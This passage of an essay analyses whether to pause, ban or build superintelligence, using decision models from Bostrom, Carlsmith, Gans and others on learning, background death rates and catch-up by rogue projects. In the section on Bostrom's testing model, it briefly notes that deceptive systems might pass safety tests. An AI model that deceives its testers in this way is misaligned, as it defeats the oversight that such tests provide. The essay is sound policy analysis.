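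Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a world under a permanent ban with. Bostrom and Ord compare it with what humanity could have become, so a peaceful civilisation could count as a catastrophe even if nearly everyone in it was glad to be alive. H.F. compares it with ordinary human life, and asks what is so wrong with more of that. H.F.'s view seems to give too little weight to disease and early death, which the ban would impose on people who never agreed to it. But Bostrom and Ord's view has the strange consequence that people might live through an existential catastrophe without noticing that anything had gone wrong.

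This dispute directly affects the case for the pause. The worked examples value a future without superintelligence at 40, compared with 100 for a good superintelligence. Someone who shares H.F.'s original view might value it at 90. With a 60 per cent chance that building goes well, a permanent ban is then worth 90, building is worth 60, and a pause that never fails is worth 96. With the earlier failure rates, the pause is worth about 82, so the ban is the best option. A planner with these values could agree that the ban was irreversible and still choose it, because she would lose little by being unable to reverse it.

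## What a pause could teach, and who would act on it

H.F. and Bostrom could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a permanent ban, because they value an ordinary human future so differently. So during a pause, people might learn more than whether superintelligence would be safe. They might also discover how good life without it can become, and change their minds about which futures are worth wanting.

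### Safety, alternatives and values

Some safety research needs little more than time. Mathematicians could work on alignment theory for decades without new chips. But Bostrom points out that until an AGI exists, safety researchers lack the systems that will matter most. They can study weaker systems and devise methods that seem likely to scale up, but they can't test those methods on an architecture nobody has invented. A very strict pause would make this worse. Carlsmith thinks restraint is difficult partly because a regime must also leave room for the alignment research it is meant to give time to.

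People could learn about the alternatives without building anything close to superintelligence. Thirty years of work would show how much progress ordinary medicine can make against ageing, and whether Aguirre or Carlsmith is right about how many of the benefits tool AI can deliver. Some of this work needs fairly capable specialised systems, so a very low limit on training would slow it down.

Such knowledge could change the decision. In the base example, building is worth 60 and a future without superintelligence 40. Suppose that 40 is an average, and the true value is equally likely to be 10 or 70. A planner who waits to learn which it is, but learns nothing about safety, builds if the value is 10 and refrains if it is 70. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65, or 5 more than building now. If she also gets perfect news about safety, the news about alternatives adds nothing, because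 she would build a safe system and reject an unsafe one whether the alternative is worth 10 or 70. Research on alternatives is therefore most useful when safety tests are poor.

Learning about values takes time, open argument, and perhaps some experience of living differently. It is much less clear what would count as success.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists call learning passive when information arrives simply with time, and active when people have to do something to get it, as in Graham-Tomasi's example of drilling for oil. Two recent models of AI regulation reach different conclusions largely because one assumes passive learning and the other assumes active learning.

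Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that news arrives with time. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after which half of the sectors using it can't switch back. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Every quiet year makes the planner more confident that none is coming:

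μ̇ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, μ̇ is its rate of change, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, set at 0.05. The probability falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

The planner should therefore adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth slows adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology's harms grow with its power, and because faster growth makes a few years' delay matter less compared with everything that comes later. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth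 speeds up adoption instead.

In this model the planner grows more confident even if no sector has adopted anything. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by noting that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems fair for disinformation or cyberattacks, but much weaker for superintelligence. Ten years without superintelligence are hardly evidence that it would be safe, so anything people learned during a pause would have to come from research. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that early adoption might teach people something, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

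In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing that AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that uses it in the first period. He uses the term "lab learning" for the alternative, in which researchers can discover harm without any real-world use.

Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but that there is a 36 per cent chance it is harmful and also does damage of 30 in each period. These figures are invented, and they ignore discounting. Full use then loses 0.8 per period on average, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would never start. With learning by doing, she accepts that loss in the first period, because in 64 per cent of cases no harm appears and she gains 10 in the second. If she can't withdraw AI once people use it,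 full use would lose 1.6 on average over the two periods, and she does best to begin with about 44 per cent of the economy.

| How harm comes to light | Can she withdraw AI? | Best use in the first period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | 100% | 5.6 |
| Only through use | No | 44% | 0.6 |
| A laboratory test that is always right | Yes or no | None | 6.4 |

By contrast, Gans finds that optimists, who consider AI worth adopting on present evidence, have a reason to slow down if adoption is irreversible and they expect to learn more, whether from use or from a laboratory. He therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about optimists facing an irreversible choice, and disagrees mainly about pessimists and about technologies that people can abandon.

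Gans's argument for starting early doesn't carry over well to superintelligence. He is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and weak cybersecurity, and in his model, as in the earlier calculation about building a tenth of the project, a partial start does only partial damage. But his point about the limits of laboratories does apply. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave over several years. Passive loss of control is this kind of danger, so a pause that also kept today's AI out of ordinary use would teach people little about it.

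Gans also argues that learning one design is dangerous helps regulators only if they have another to switch to, and that by then the industry may be too committed to the first to change. He therefore wants public funding for a variety of approaches. A pause could give the neglected ones time to catch up.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course between waiting and general use. A regulator either releases an algorithm at once or tests it in a sandbox (a restricted trial), then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They show that this achieves the best outcome for society in their model. For superintelligence, it would do so only if the sandbox contained the system.

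### Studying the system before releasing it

Bostrom's phased model combines learning by doing with waiting. Developers build an AGI but hold it back from general use while they study it. He expects safety work to speed up at that point, because researchers can examine the real system, try it out under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to help them. The easiest problems go first, so progress then slows down again. He divides the period after AGI becomes available as follows:

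- For 0.3 years, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate of 70 per cent a year.
- For the next year, the rate is 25 per cent.
- For five more years, it is 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the scenario.
- After that, it is 2 per cent a year for ever.

At these rates the risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months. At 5 per cent a year, one of the two rates Bostrom uses for the time before AGI, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

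The planner chooses how long to hold the system back, weighing the falling risk against the deaths of people who might have lived to benefit. Bostrom reports the best pause for several levels of initial risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if someone could launch an AGI today. These are three of his eight scenarios, all with the slower rate of 5 per cent:

| Years until AGI is available | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
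|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | No pause | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 20 | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

If the planner can also bring AGI forward, she often should. If AGI is twenty years away and the initial risk is 50 per cent, her best plan would be to reach AGI immediately, if she could, and then pause for 1.3 years. On these assumptions, a long pause before AGI exists is a poor way to improve safety.

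But these results depend mostly on the model's assumptions. Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. He chose the rates to illustrate a pattern he finds plausible, and nobody has measured them. The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study a finished AGI for years without any risk that it escapes or that someone steals it. If that assumption is wrong, the danger of having built the system offsets part of the safety gained from working on it.

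### A policy in place of a date

In Bostrom's testing model, unlike the phased model, the planner doesn't know the initial risk. When AGI becomes available, she considers risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, she runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

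The first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A failure raises the planner's estimate to about 64 per cent, and a pass lowers it to about 24 per cent. As Bostrom says, these tests are better at picking out terrible systems than at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Also, once progress has slowed to 5 per cent a year, more than four years pass between tests.

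Bostrom computes the best policy by working backwards from the last period. For each date and each set of beliefs, the policy specifies whether the planner should launch or keep waiting. If AGI were available today and the slower rate applied, she would wait an average of 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk was 1 per cent, and 8.9 years for one at 99 per cent. A planner without tests would have to choose the same launch date whatever the system's true risk.

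With tests, Bostrom's planner waits an average of 5.05 years, against 3.9 without them, and launches at an average risk of 20.6 per cent instead of 22.9. When progress is faster in the middle years, tests instead shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Tests leave her about 3 or 4 per cent better off in both cases, since good results let her stop waiting. In the other six scenarios the gain is below 2 per cent, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being few and crude.

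These launches still have roughly a one-in-six or one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's planner accepts this because she takes the person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, she could use the same tests but would want many more passes. The model also assumes that the most dangerous systems fail the tests most often, but deceptive systems might not.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill give learning about values a much larger role. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection and guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on it. MacAskill defends the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that past societies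 were confident that slavery was acceptable, and that ours has probably made mistakes just as serious.

Ord's reflection begins once the great dangers are under control, so it supports an indefinite pause less than it seems to. A pause on superintelligence would begin while countries still had nuclear weapons and some governments were probably looking for ways to cheat.

Hanson, the critic of value lock-in, attacked the long reflection in a 2021 blog post. He argued that small local changes add up within decades to changes too difficult to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. His objection seems right for a reflection that stops all such change, but a pause on one technology would require much less intrusion. MacAskill himself doubts that a full long reflection will happen. He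 would settle for a "morally exploratory world", in which societies try out different ways of living and the better ideas gradually spread. He also acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

Another objection is that moral change may not be learning. Quasi-option value exists only if there is something to learn. If moral opinions merely drift, as fashions do, a planner today has no reason to prefer the choices of people in 2300 to her own. Even philosophers who believe in moral truth disagree about whether more time would bring people closer to it.

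People can still correct factual mistakes and contradictions behind their values, whether or not there is a moral truth. For instance, H.F. and Bostrom might disagree less if they knew what a healthy life of 200 years was like. But nobody will learn that just by thinking, so a pause would help only if medicine extended lives in the meantime. And if the reflection takes centuries, it will be very hard to justify on a person-affecting view, because everyone alive when it starts will be dead before it ends.

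### Who would use the option

In all of these models, a careful planner makes the decisions. Bostrom notes in passing that the value of safety tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Acemoglu and Lensman show one way this could fail. The companies in their model see the same news as the planner but bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt the technology too early. More research wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from the companies' incentives.

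A similar problem comes up in debates about human extinction. In their 2018 essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz considered the worry that humanity's long-term future might contain more suffering than happiness. Part of their answer is that survival, unlike extinction, keeps a choice open. Later generations will probably know more, and if they find that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can decide against it.

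The usual reply is that the option is worth little in exactly the cases that cause the worry. Winston Oswald-Drummond argued this in a 2023 essay, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. Later people would give up a terrible future only if they were well informed, cared about the victims and could act together, and people like that are unlikely to create a terrible future. Cruel or reckless people might create one, and they wouldn't use the option to give it up. Giving them more choices could even make things worse.

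The same reply applies to a pause, and it has nothing to do with cheating. Suppose that the pause holds until the agreed moment and the safety evidence is perfect, but the officials in charge may be under such pressure that they declare the conditions met whatever the evidence shows. Let q be the chance that they act on the evidence, and p the chance that building would go well. The pause is worth 40 + 60p if they do and 100p if they don't, so it beats a permanent ban, worth 40, only if

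q > (40 − 100p) / (40(1 − p))

A planner who puts the chance of success at 30 per cent should prefer the pause if later officials are at least 36 per cent likely to act on the evidence. That threshold rises to 63 per cent if she puts the chance of success at 20 per cent, and to 83 per cent if she puts it at 10 per cent. If pressure also rushes the build and makes it a third less likely to succeed, the 36 per cent threshold rises to 53 per cent.

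Someone who leans towards building draws the opposite conclusion. If she sees a 60 per cent chance of success and the same risk of a hasty build, she should build now unless later officials are at least 56 per cent likely to act on the evidence. So distrust of later officials weakens the case for the pause, but it favours the ban only for a planner who already leaned against building.

### The case for binding later deciders

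This gives the best argument for a permanent ban, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that superintelligence could never be safe. If building it would probably go badly, and people later would build it anyway because a rival was close or an election was due, it is better to take away the option, since they would misuse it.

Economists have a more general argument for binding a government to rules. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that always picks the best policy at the time can do worse than one that must follow a rule, because people plan around the choices they expect it to make. AI companies that expected a pause to end would keep their engineers and chips ready and lobby to end it early. If they believed a ban was permanent, the engineers would find other jobs, and the government would face less pressure to lift it.

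But a ban has to restrain the same people its supporters don't trust. For the planner who puts the chance of success at 30 per cent, the pause is worth 35.6 and the ban 40 if later officials are only 20 per cent likely to act on the evidence. If the officials who would have ignored the evidence also overturn the ban half the time, its value falls to 36, and it loses nearly all of its advantage over the pause. The weakness of legal entrenchment therefore counts against the precommitment case too.

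The people who would write the ban may also be no wiser than the people it would bind. Ulysses bound himself because he knew what the Sirens would do to him. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in his 1999 book *Law and Disagreement* that constitutional limits often don't work this way, because people disagree about what is right and one side uses its temporary majority to bind the other. A permanent ban on superintelligence fits his description fairly well. The people writing it would know less about AI than any later generation, and would face commercial and military pressures of their own. Carlsmith notes that some of today's actors may hold false beliefs about the risks, or values that make them rush ahead whatever anyone else does. If such people can't be trusted to lift a pause, it is hard to see why they should write a permanent rule.

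Supporters of a ban could answer that governments would agree to one only at an unusually sober moment, perhaps after a narrow escape. That is possible, though a narrow escape might also cause panic. They could add that the two mistakes aren't equally bad, because wrongly lifting a pause might kill everyone, while people could repeal a mistaken ban. But if later people can repeal a ban because it seems mistaken, they can also repeal it under pressure. Any safeguard against unwise repeal will also block a justified one, unless it includes a way to distinguish the two.

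It may be more promising to improve who makes the later decisions and how they make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests ways to make it more likely that the politicians and executives with most power over superintelligence are competent and accountable. It also proposes building AI tools for collective decision-making and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no small group gains control. If such measures raised the chance that officials act on the evidence from 20 to 50 per cent, the pause in the last example would be worth 44, more than an unbreakable ban. Nobody knows how to bring about such a large improvement, but a rise to 36 per cent would be enough to match the ban.

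## What a year of waiting costs

Better tests and better officials take time, and the worked examples have mostly left out the harm that occurs while waiting for them. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how the background hazard, from disease and old age to nuclear war, compares with the rate at which superintelligence becomes safer to build.

### When to stop waiting

Let m be the yearly background hazard, and let p(t) be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch a superintelligence after waiting t years. A planner who cares only about reaching a good superintelligence has to survive the wait and then the launch. Her chance of doing both is

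e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor shrinks as she waits, and the second grows if research is making a launch safer. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment at which the two effects balance:

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = m

Here −p′(t) is the yearly fall in the risk. She should wait as long as that fall, divided by 1 − p, exceeds m. We divide by 1 − p because the background hazard prevents a good superintelligence only if the launch would have succeeded.

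Suppose the risk starts at 30 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, so that p(t) = 0.3e^(−0.1t). She should then launch once the risk has fallen to m / (m + 0.1). The starting risk and the rate are invented, but the three values of m come from the debate:

| Yearly hazard (m) | What it represents | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both wait and launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
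| 2.5% | Death, for someone with 40 years left on average | 4 years | 20% | 72% |
| 0.75% | Death, from the share of people who die each year | 15 years | 7% | 83% |
| 0.1% | Existential catastrophe from causes other than AI | 34 years | 1% | 96% |

Launching today would succeed 70 per cent of the time in every case. Two people could agree about every technical question and still differ by thirty years about how long to pause, because they use different values for the hazard, m. Using the wrong value also lowers the chance of success. If the hazard is really 2.5 per cent and the planner waits 34 years, her chance falls to 42 per cent. If it is really 0.1 per cent and she launches after four years, her chance is 80 per cent, when it could have been 96 per cent had she waited longer.

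### Two ways of counting deaths

Bostrom gets the figure of 2.5 per cent by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He rounds the result to 40 years and takes one-fortieth as the yearly risk of death. Carlsmith divides about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people and gets 0.75 per cent. He thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by an important margin, but admits that he hasn't fully worked out why the two differ.

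Ageing seems to explain most of the gap. At a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, people would live another 40 years on average, but 22 per cent would die within ten years, compared with 7 per cent at Carlsmith's rate. The real population is fairly young, so few people will die soon, but the death rate among those alive today will rise as they age. Carlsmith's rate therefore suits a pause of a few years but is too low for one of several decades.

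A death rate that starts at 0.75 per cent and grows by 3.7 per cent of itself each year fits both facts, since it also gives people an average of about 40 more years to live. With that rate, the best wait in the example is 11 years. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to wait more than twice as long as they would with a constant rate of 2.5 per cent.

The remaining gap, between 0.75 and 0.1 per cent, is moral and depends on whether the planner is trying to get existing people or humanity as a whole to a good superintelligence.

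### Counting the years before launch

The timing rule ignores a lot, most importantly the value of life before launch. It treats dying in a failed launch tomorrow the same as dying in one after forty more happy years. It also gives a permanent ban no value, because a planner who never launches never reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom's person-affecting model fills this gap by counting years of life. If m₀ is the yearly chance of death before launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, the average number of years that people can expect is

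E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

The first term covers the years before launch and the second covers the years after it. Bostrom assumes that a good superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

The years before launch hardly matter compared with 1,400 years. Including them lengthens the best wait in the example from 4.1 to 4.3 years. But if superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the best wait would be 15 years. Bostrom's preference for short pauses therefore depends on expecting superintelligence to more or less defeat ageing.

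### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching today gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if x is below about 97 per cent. If life after launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence instead added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

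The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching with a permanent ban, so it is mainly an argument against the ban, though people can easily misread it as an argument for going ahead. If the planner can also wait, and safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, she should launch at once only if the risk is already below about 19 per cent. That threshold would barely change even if life after launch were infinitely good, because she would also have more to lose from a failed launch.

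These are some of the delays that Bostrom calculates for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
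| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is high and progress in reducing it is slow but not negligible. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, people would die waiting for very little. For example, if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the planner should launch at any risk below about 69 per cent, because the improvement is too slow to justify the deaths during the wait.

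### Impatience, caution and better medicine

Bostrom then changes what the planner values. The columns below are cumulative, so each keeps the changes to its left:

| Starting risk and yearly fall | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, none | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20%, 10% a year | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
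| 50%, 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At 3 per cent, a rate many economists would consider ordinary, 1,400 expected years count for only about 33, and 40 years for about 18. The threshold for launching now instead of never then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can also favour launching earlier, because an impatient planner wants that better life sooner.

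Risk aversion matters because few people would bet their remaining years on a coin toss, even for a chance to double them. Bostrom's planner values x years at x^0.74, up to a constant, a curve he takes from studies in health economics. She would refuse to bet her remaining years on a coin toss that could double them, but would accept if it could triple them. Many people would presumably refuse the second bet too, so his correction for risk aversion may be too small.

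Better medicine would mean fewer deaths during a wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting fifty years would then involve about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now, and the planner could take this into account before the treatments arrived. In the timing example, cutting m from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent lengthens the best wait from 4 to 25 years. Research on ageing is therefore unusually useful during a pause, since it saves lives and allows more time for safety work.

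The prospect of longer life also explains much of the risk that related economic models accept. Bostrom cites a 2024 paper by Charles Jones in which a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. The planner should tolerate far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He also complains that the model counts years and well-being but not what people want. He expects that ordinary people would find it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and certainly wouldn't answer 95 per cent.

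In online discussions of the paper, Bostrom has said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He defends working out its implications because it may be part of a more plausible mixed view. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. This is a fair defence of studying the view's implications, though it doesn't show that governments should act on them.

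Bostrom's answer about preferences is weaker. He considers grandparents who would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people who would want to hurry for their parents' sake, and guesses that the two roughly cancel out. But Häggström cares about generations not yet born, and nothing in the model offsets that concern. Carlsmith has a related doubt. If the model described people's real interests, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. Hardly anyone is, and he isn't sure they're wrong.

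Häggström would also want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. His demand seems reasonable, but a similar one applies to a pause, since nobody has asked the people who would die during it for their consent.

Other critics note that the model gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest very long lives. Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude, the planner should wait longer than the model suggests.

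Perhaps the most telling weakness is that the answer changes a lot if people care even slightly about future generations. In the timing example with m at 2.5 per cent, the planner launches after 4 years at a risk of 20 per cent. If she were willing to give up a tenth of her own chance of success for later generations, she could wait 14 years and launch at a risk of 7 per cent.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

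Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that, on an impersonal view, delay forfeits an enormous number of possible lives, because stars burn out while nobody uses their energy. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades forfeits only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while an existential catastrophe forfeits all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He already noted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, so his 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it looks.

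Delay still exposes humanity to other catastrophes. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, weighs the risk that builds up during the wait against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the timing rule from the start of the section, with m as the yearly chance of extinction.

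The impersonal view still permits some risk. With m at 0.1 per cent, humanity should launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 1 per cent if that risk falls by 10 per cent a year, or to about 9 per cent if it falls by only 1 per cent a year. A government mainly concerned with its own survival would accept more risk. If it saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would launch at about 9 per cent even if the launch risk were falling by 10 per cent a year. So the people in control could have good reasons of their own to launch sooner than humanity should.

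Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on how much weight existing people get. He assumes that existential risk from other causes is 10 per cent over a century, or 0.1 per cent a year, rounding up Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 per cent. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk from AI that fast for some years, though maybe not for decades. In the timing example, the risk falls by nearly 3 points in the first year, but by only 0.1 points a year after 34 years.

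He concludes that if some supporters of a pause insist on formal proof of safety, or on near-total agreement among experts, the background hazard may eventually do more harm than the remaining risk from AI. The test for lifting a pause should therefore take into account how fast safety is still improving. Nobody has measured this rate, and if it is close to zero, even an impersonal planner has little reason to wait.

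### Hazards that rise during a pause

The background hazard may not stay constant. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. Specialised AI could help people make new biological weapons, or it could raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war, whereas new medicines need years of trials before they reach most patients. In the timing example, the planner should launch at once if m doubles from 2.5 to 5 per cent.

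Humanity can wait longer, but its optimal wait still shrinks if the yearly risk of another existential catastrophe rises. If that risk started at 0.1 per cent and doubled every ten years, the optimal wait would fall from 34 years to about 20. If the risk jumped to 1 per cent and stayed there, the optimal wait would be 12 years.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as dangers that superintelligence might reduce. It argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it otherwise. This is a useful first check, but it compares the wrong quantities. A high risk from AI is no reason to wait if waiting won't reduce it, and a fairly low one may justify waiting if it is falling fast.

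Rising dangers also affect when a pause should begin. Carlsmith observes that if AI is making biological attacks easier, that is a reason to pause early, before the dangerous abilities spread. Bostrom prefers to pause late, when the finished system can be studied, but this would mean waiting in a more dangerous world. Carlsmith adds that the years after a safe superintelligence arrives might be dangerous too, so only the danger that superintelligence would remove counts against waiting. People could also use weaker AI tools to make the pause safer.

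### Whose option a pause preserves

The earlier examples involved a single planner who waits, learns and then chooses. In a real pause, many people will die while waiting. They lose any chance to benefit from superintelligence, even though humanity can still choose to build it as long as civilisation survives.

This changes how long the news is worth waiting for. In the base example, building now is worth 60, and waiting for perfect news is worth 76. Suppose that people who die before the news comes have had an ordinary life, worth 40. If a share s of today's population is still alive when it comes, waiting is worth

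0.6 × (100s + 40(1 − s)) + 0.4 × 40 = 40 + 36s

This is more than 60 as long as at least 56 per cent of people survive the wait. If the death rate starts at 0.75 per cent and grows with age, the researchers have about 37 years. If the planner cares about humanity's option, and the only danger is a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing, they have about 236 years.

Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. In the timing example, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

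Bostrom rejects the argument that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life, and that the young should therefore count for more because they could still lose theirs in a failed launch. He argues that people who say they wouldn't want to live much longer are usually imagining frailty and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that the very old value their lives, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to extend their own.

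Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, might in principle let those who die during the wait still benefit from superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that even a 50 per cent chance of revival would only halve the hazard, m, and he thinks the real chance is well below that. Lowering m from 0.75 to 0.375 per cent would lengthen the best wait from 15 to 21 years, but only if nearly everyone signed up for cryonics.

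### Going ahead, pausing and banning on each view

On a person-affecting view, going ahead is right if the risk is already fairly low or if safety research is barely reducing it. If the starting risk is substantial and safety research is making good progress, a pause is better, usually for some years and perhaps for a decade or two. A permanent ban is best only if the risk is very high and will stay that way, or if people would gain little from superintelligence even if it went well.

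Going ahead now is much harder to justify on an impersonal view, because a few decades of delay lose little. A planner would need to think that the risk from superintelligence was already as low as around 1 per cent, that research had stalled, or that some other catastrophe was close. Otherwise, she should pause, possibly for several decades.

But a truly permanent ban fares no better on the impersonal view. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about 1,000 years left on average. If a good superintelligence would extend that to 100,000 years, launching today would be better than never launching, provided the risk that the launch destroys humanity is below 99 per cent. However, humanity might make itself safe by other means, such as better defences against pandemics, and then much less would be lost under a ban.

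The two views differ most over a pause that runs longer than planned. About two-thirds of the people alive at the start of a fifty-year pause would die before it ended, assuming death rates rise with age. The risk of some other existential catastrophe over those fifty years would be about 5 per cent. Someone who takes the impersonal view can accept a pause that overruns by decades if it keeps making superintelligence safer, but for most people alive today such a pause would be little different from a permanent ban.

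## How long a pause can hold, and on what terms

A pause can overrun by decades only if it holds that long. If it lapses first, the world may lose the option to forgo superintelligence. Even if every government kept its word, cheaper chips and better algorithms could bring the technology within reach of people who never agreed to the pause.

### How quickly a smaller project could catch up

Inspectors can count chips, but a dangerous project needs fewer of them as algorithms improve. Suppose the leading developer stops and a rogue project with a share s of its computing power carries on. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the rogue project draws level after

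ln(1/s) / ln(r) years

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. From their central figure, Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to match the leader's current performance, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Over the full confidence interval, the project with a tenth would need between 17 months and nearly four years.

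Other estimates vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly improvement, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates and finds halving times of six to eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks and finds somewhat higher rates than earlier work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a tenfold yearly improvement or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly that much. The highest range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements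 made after the main training run.

| Yearly improvement | Source | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
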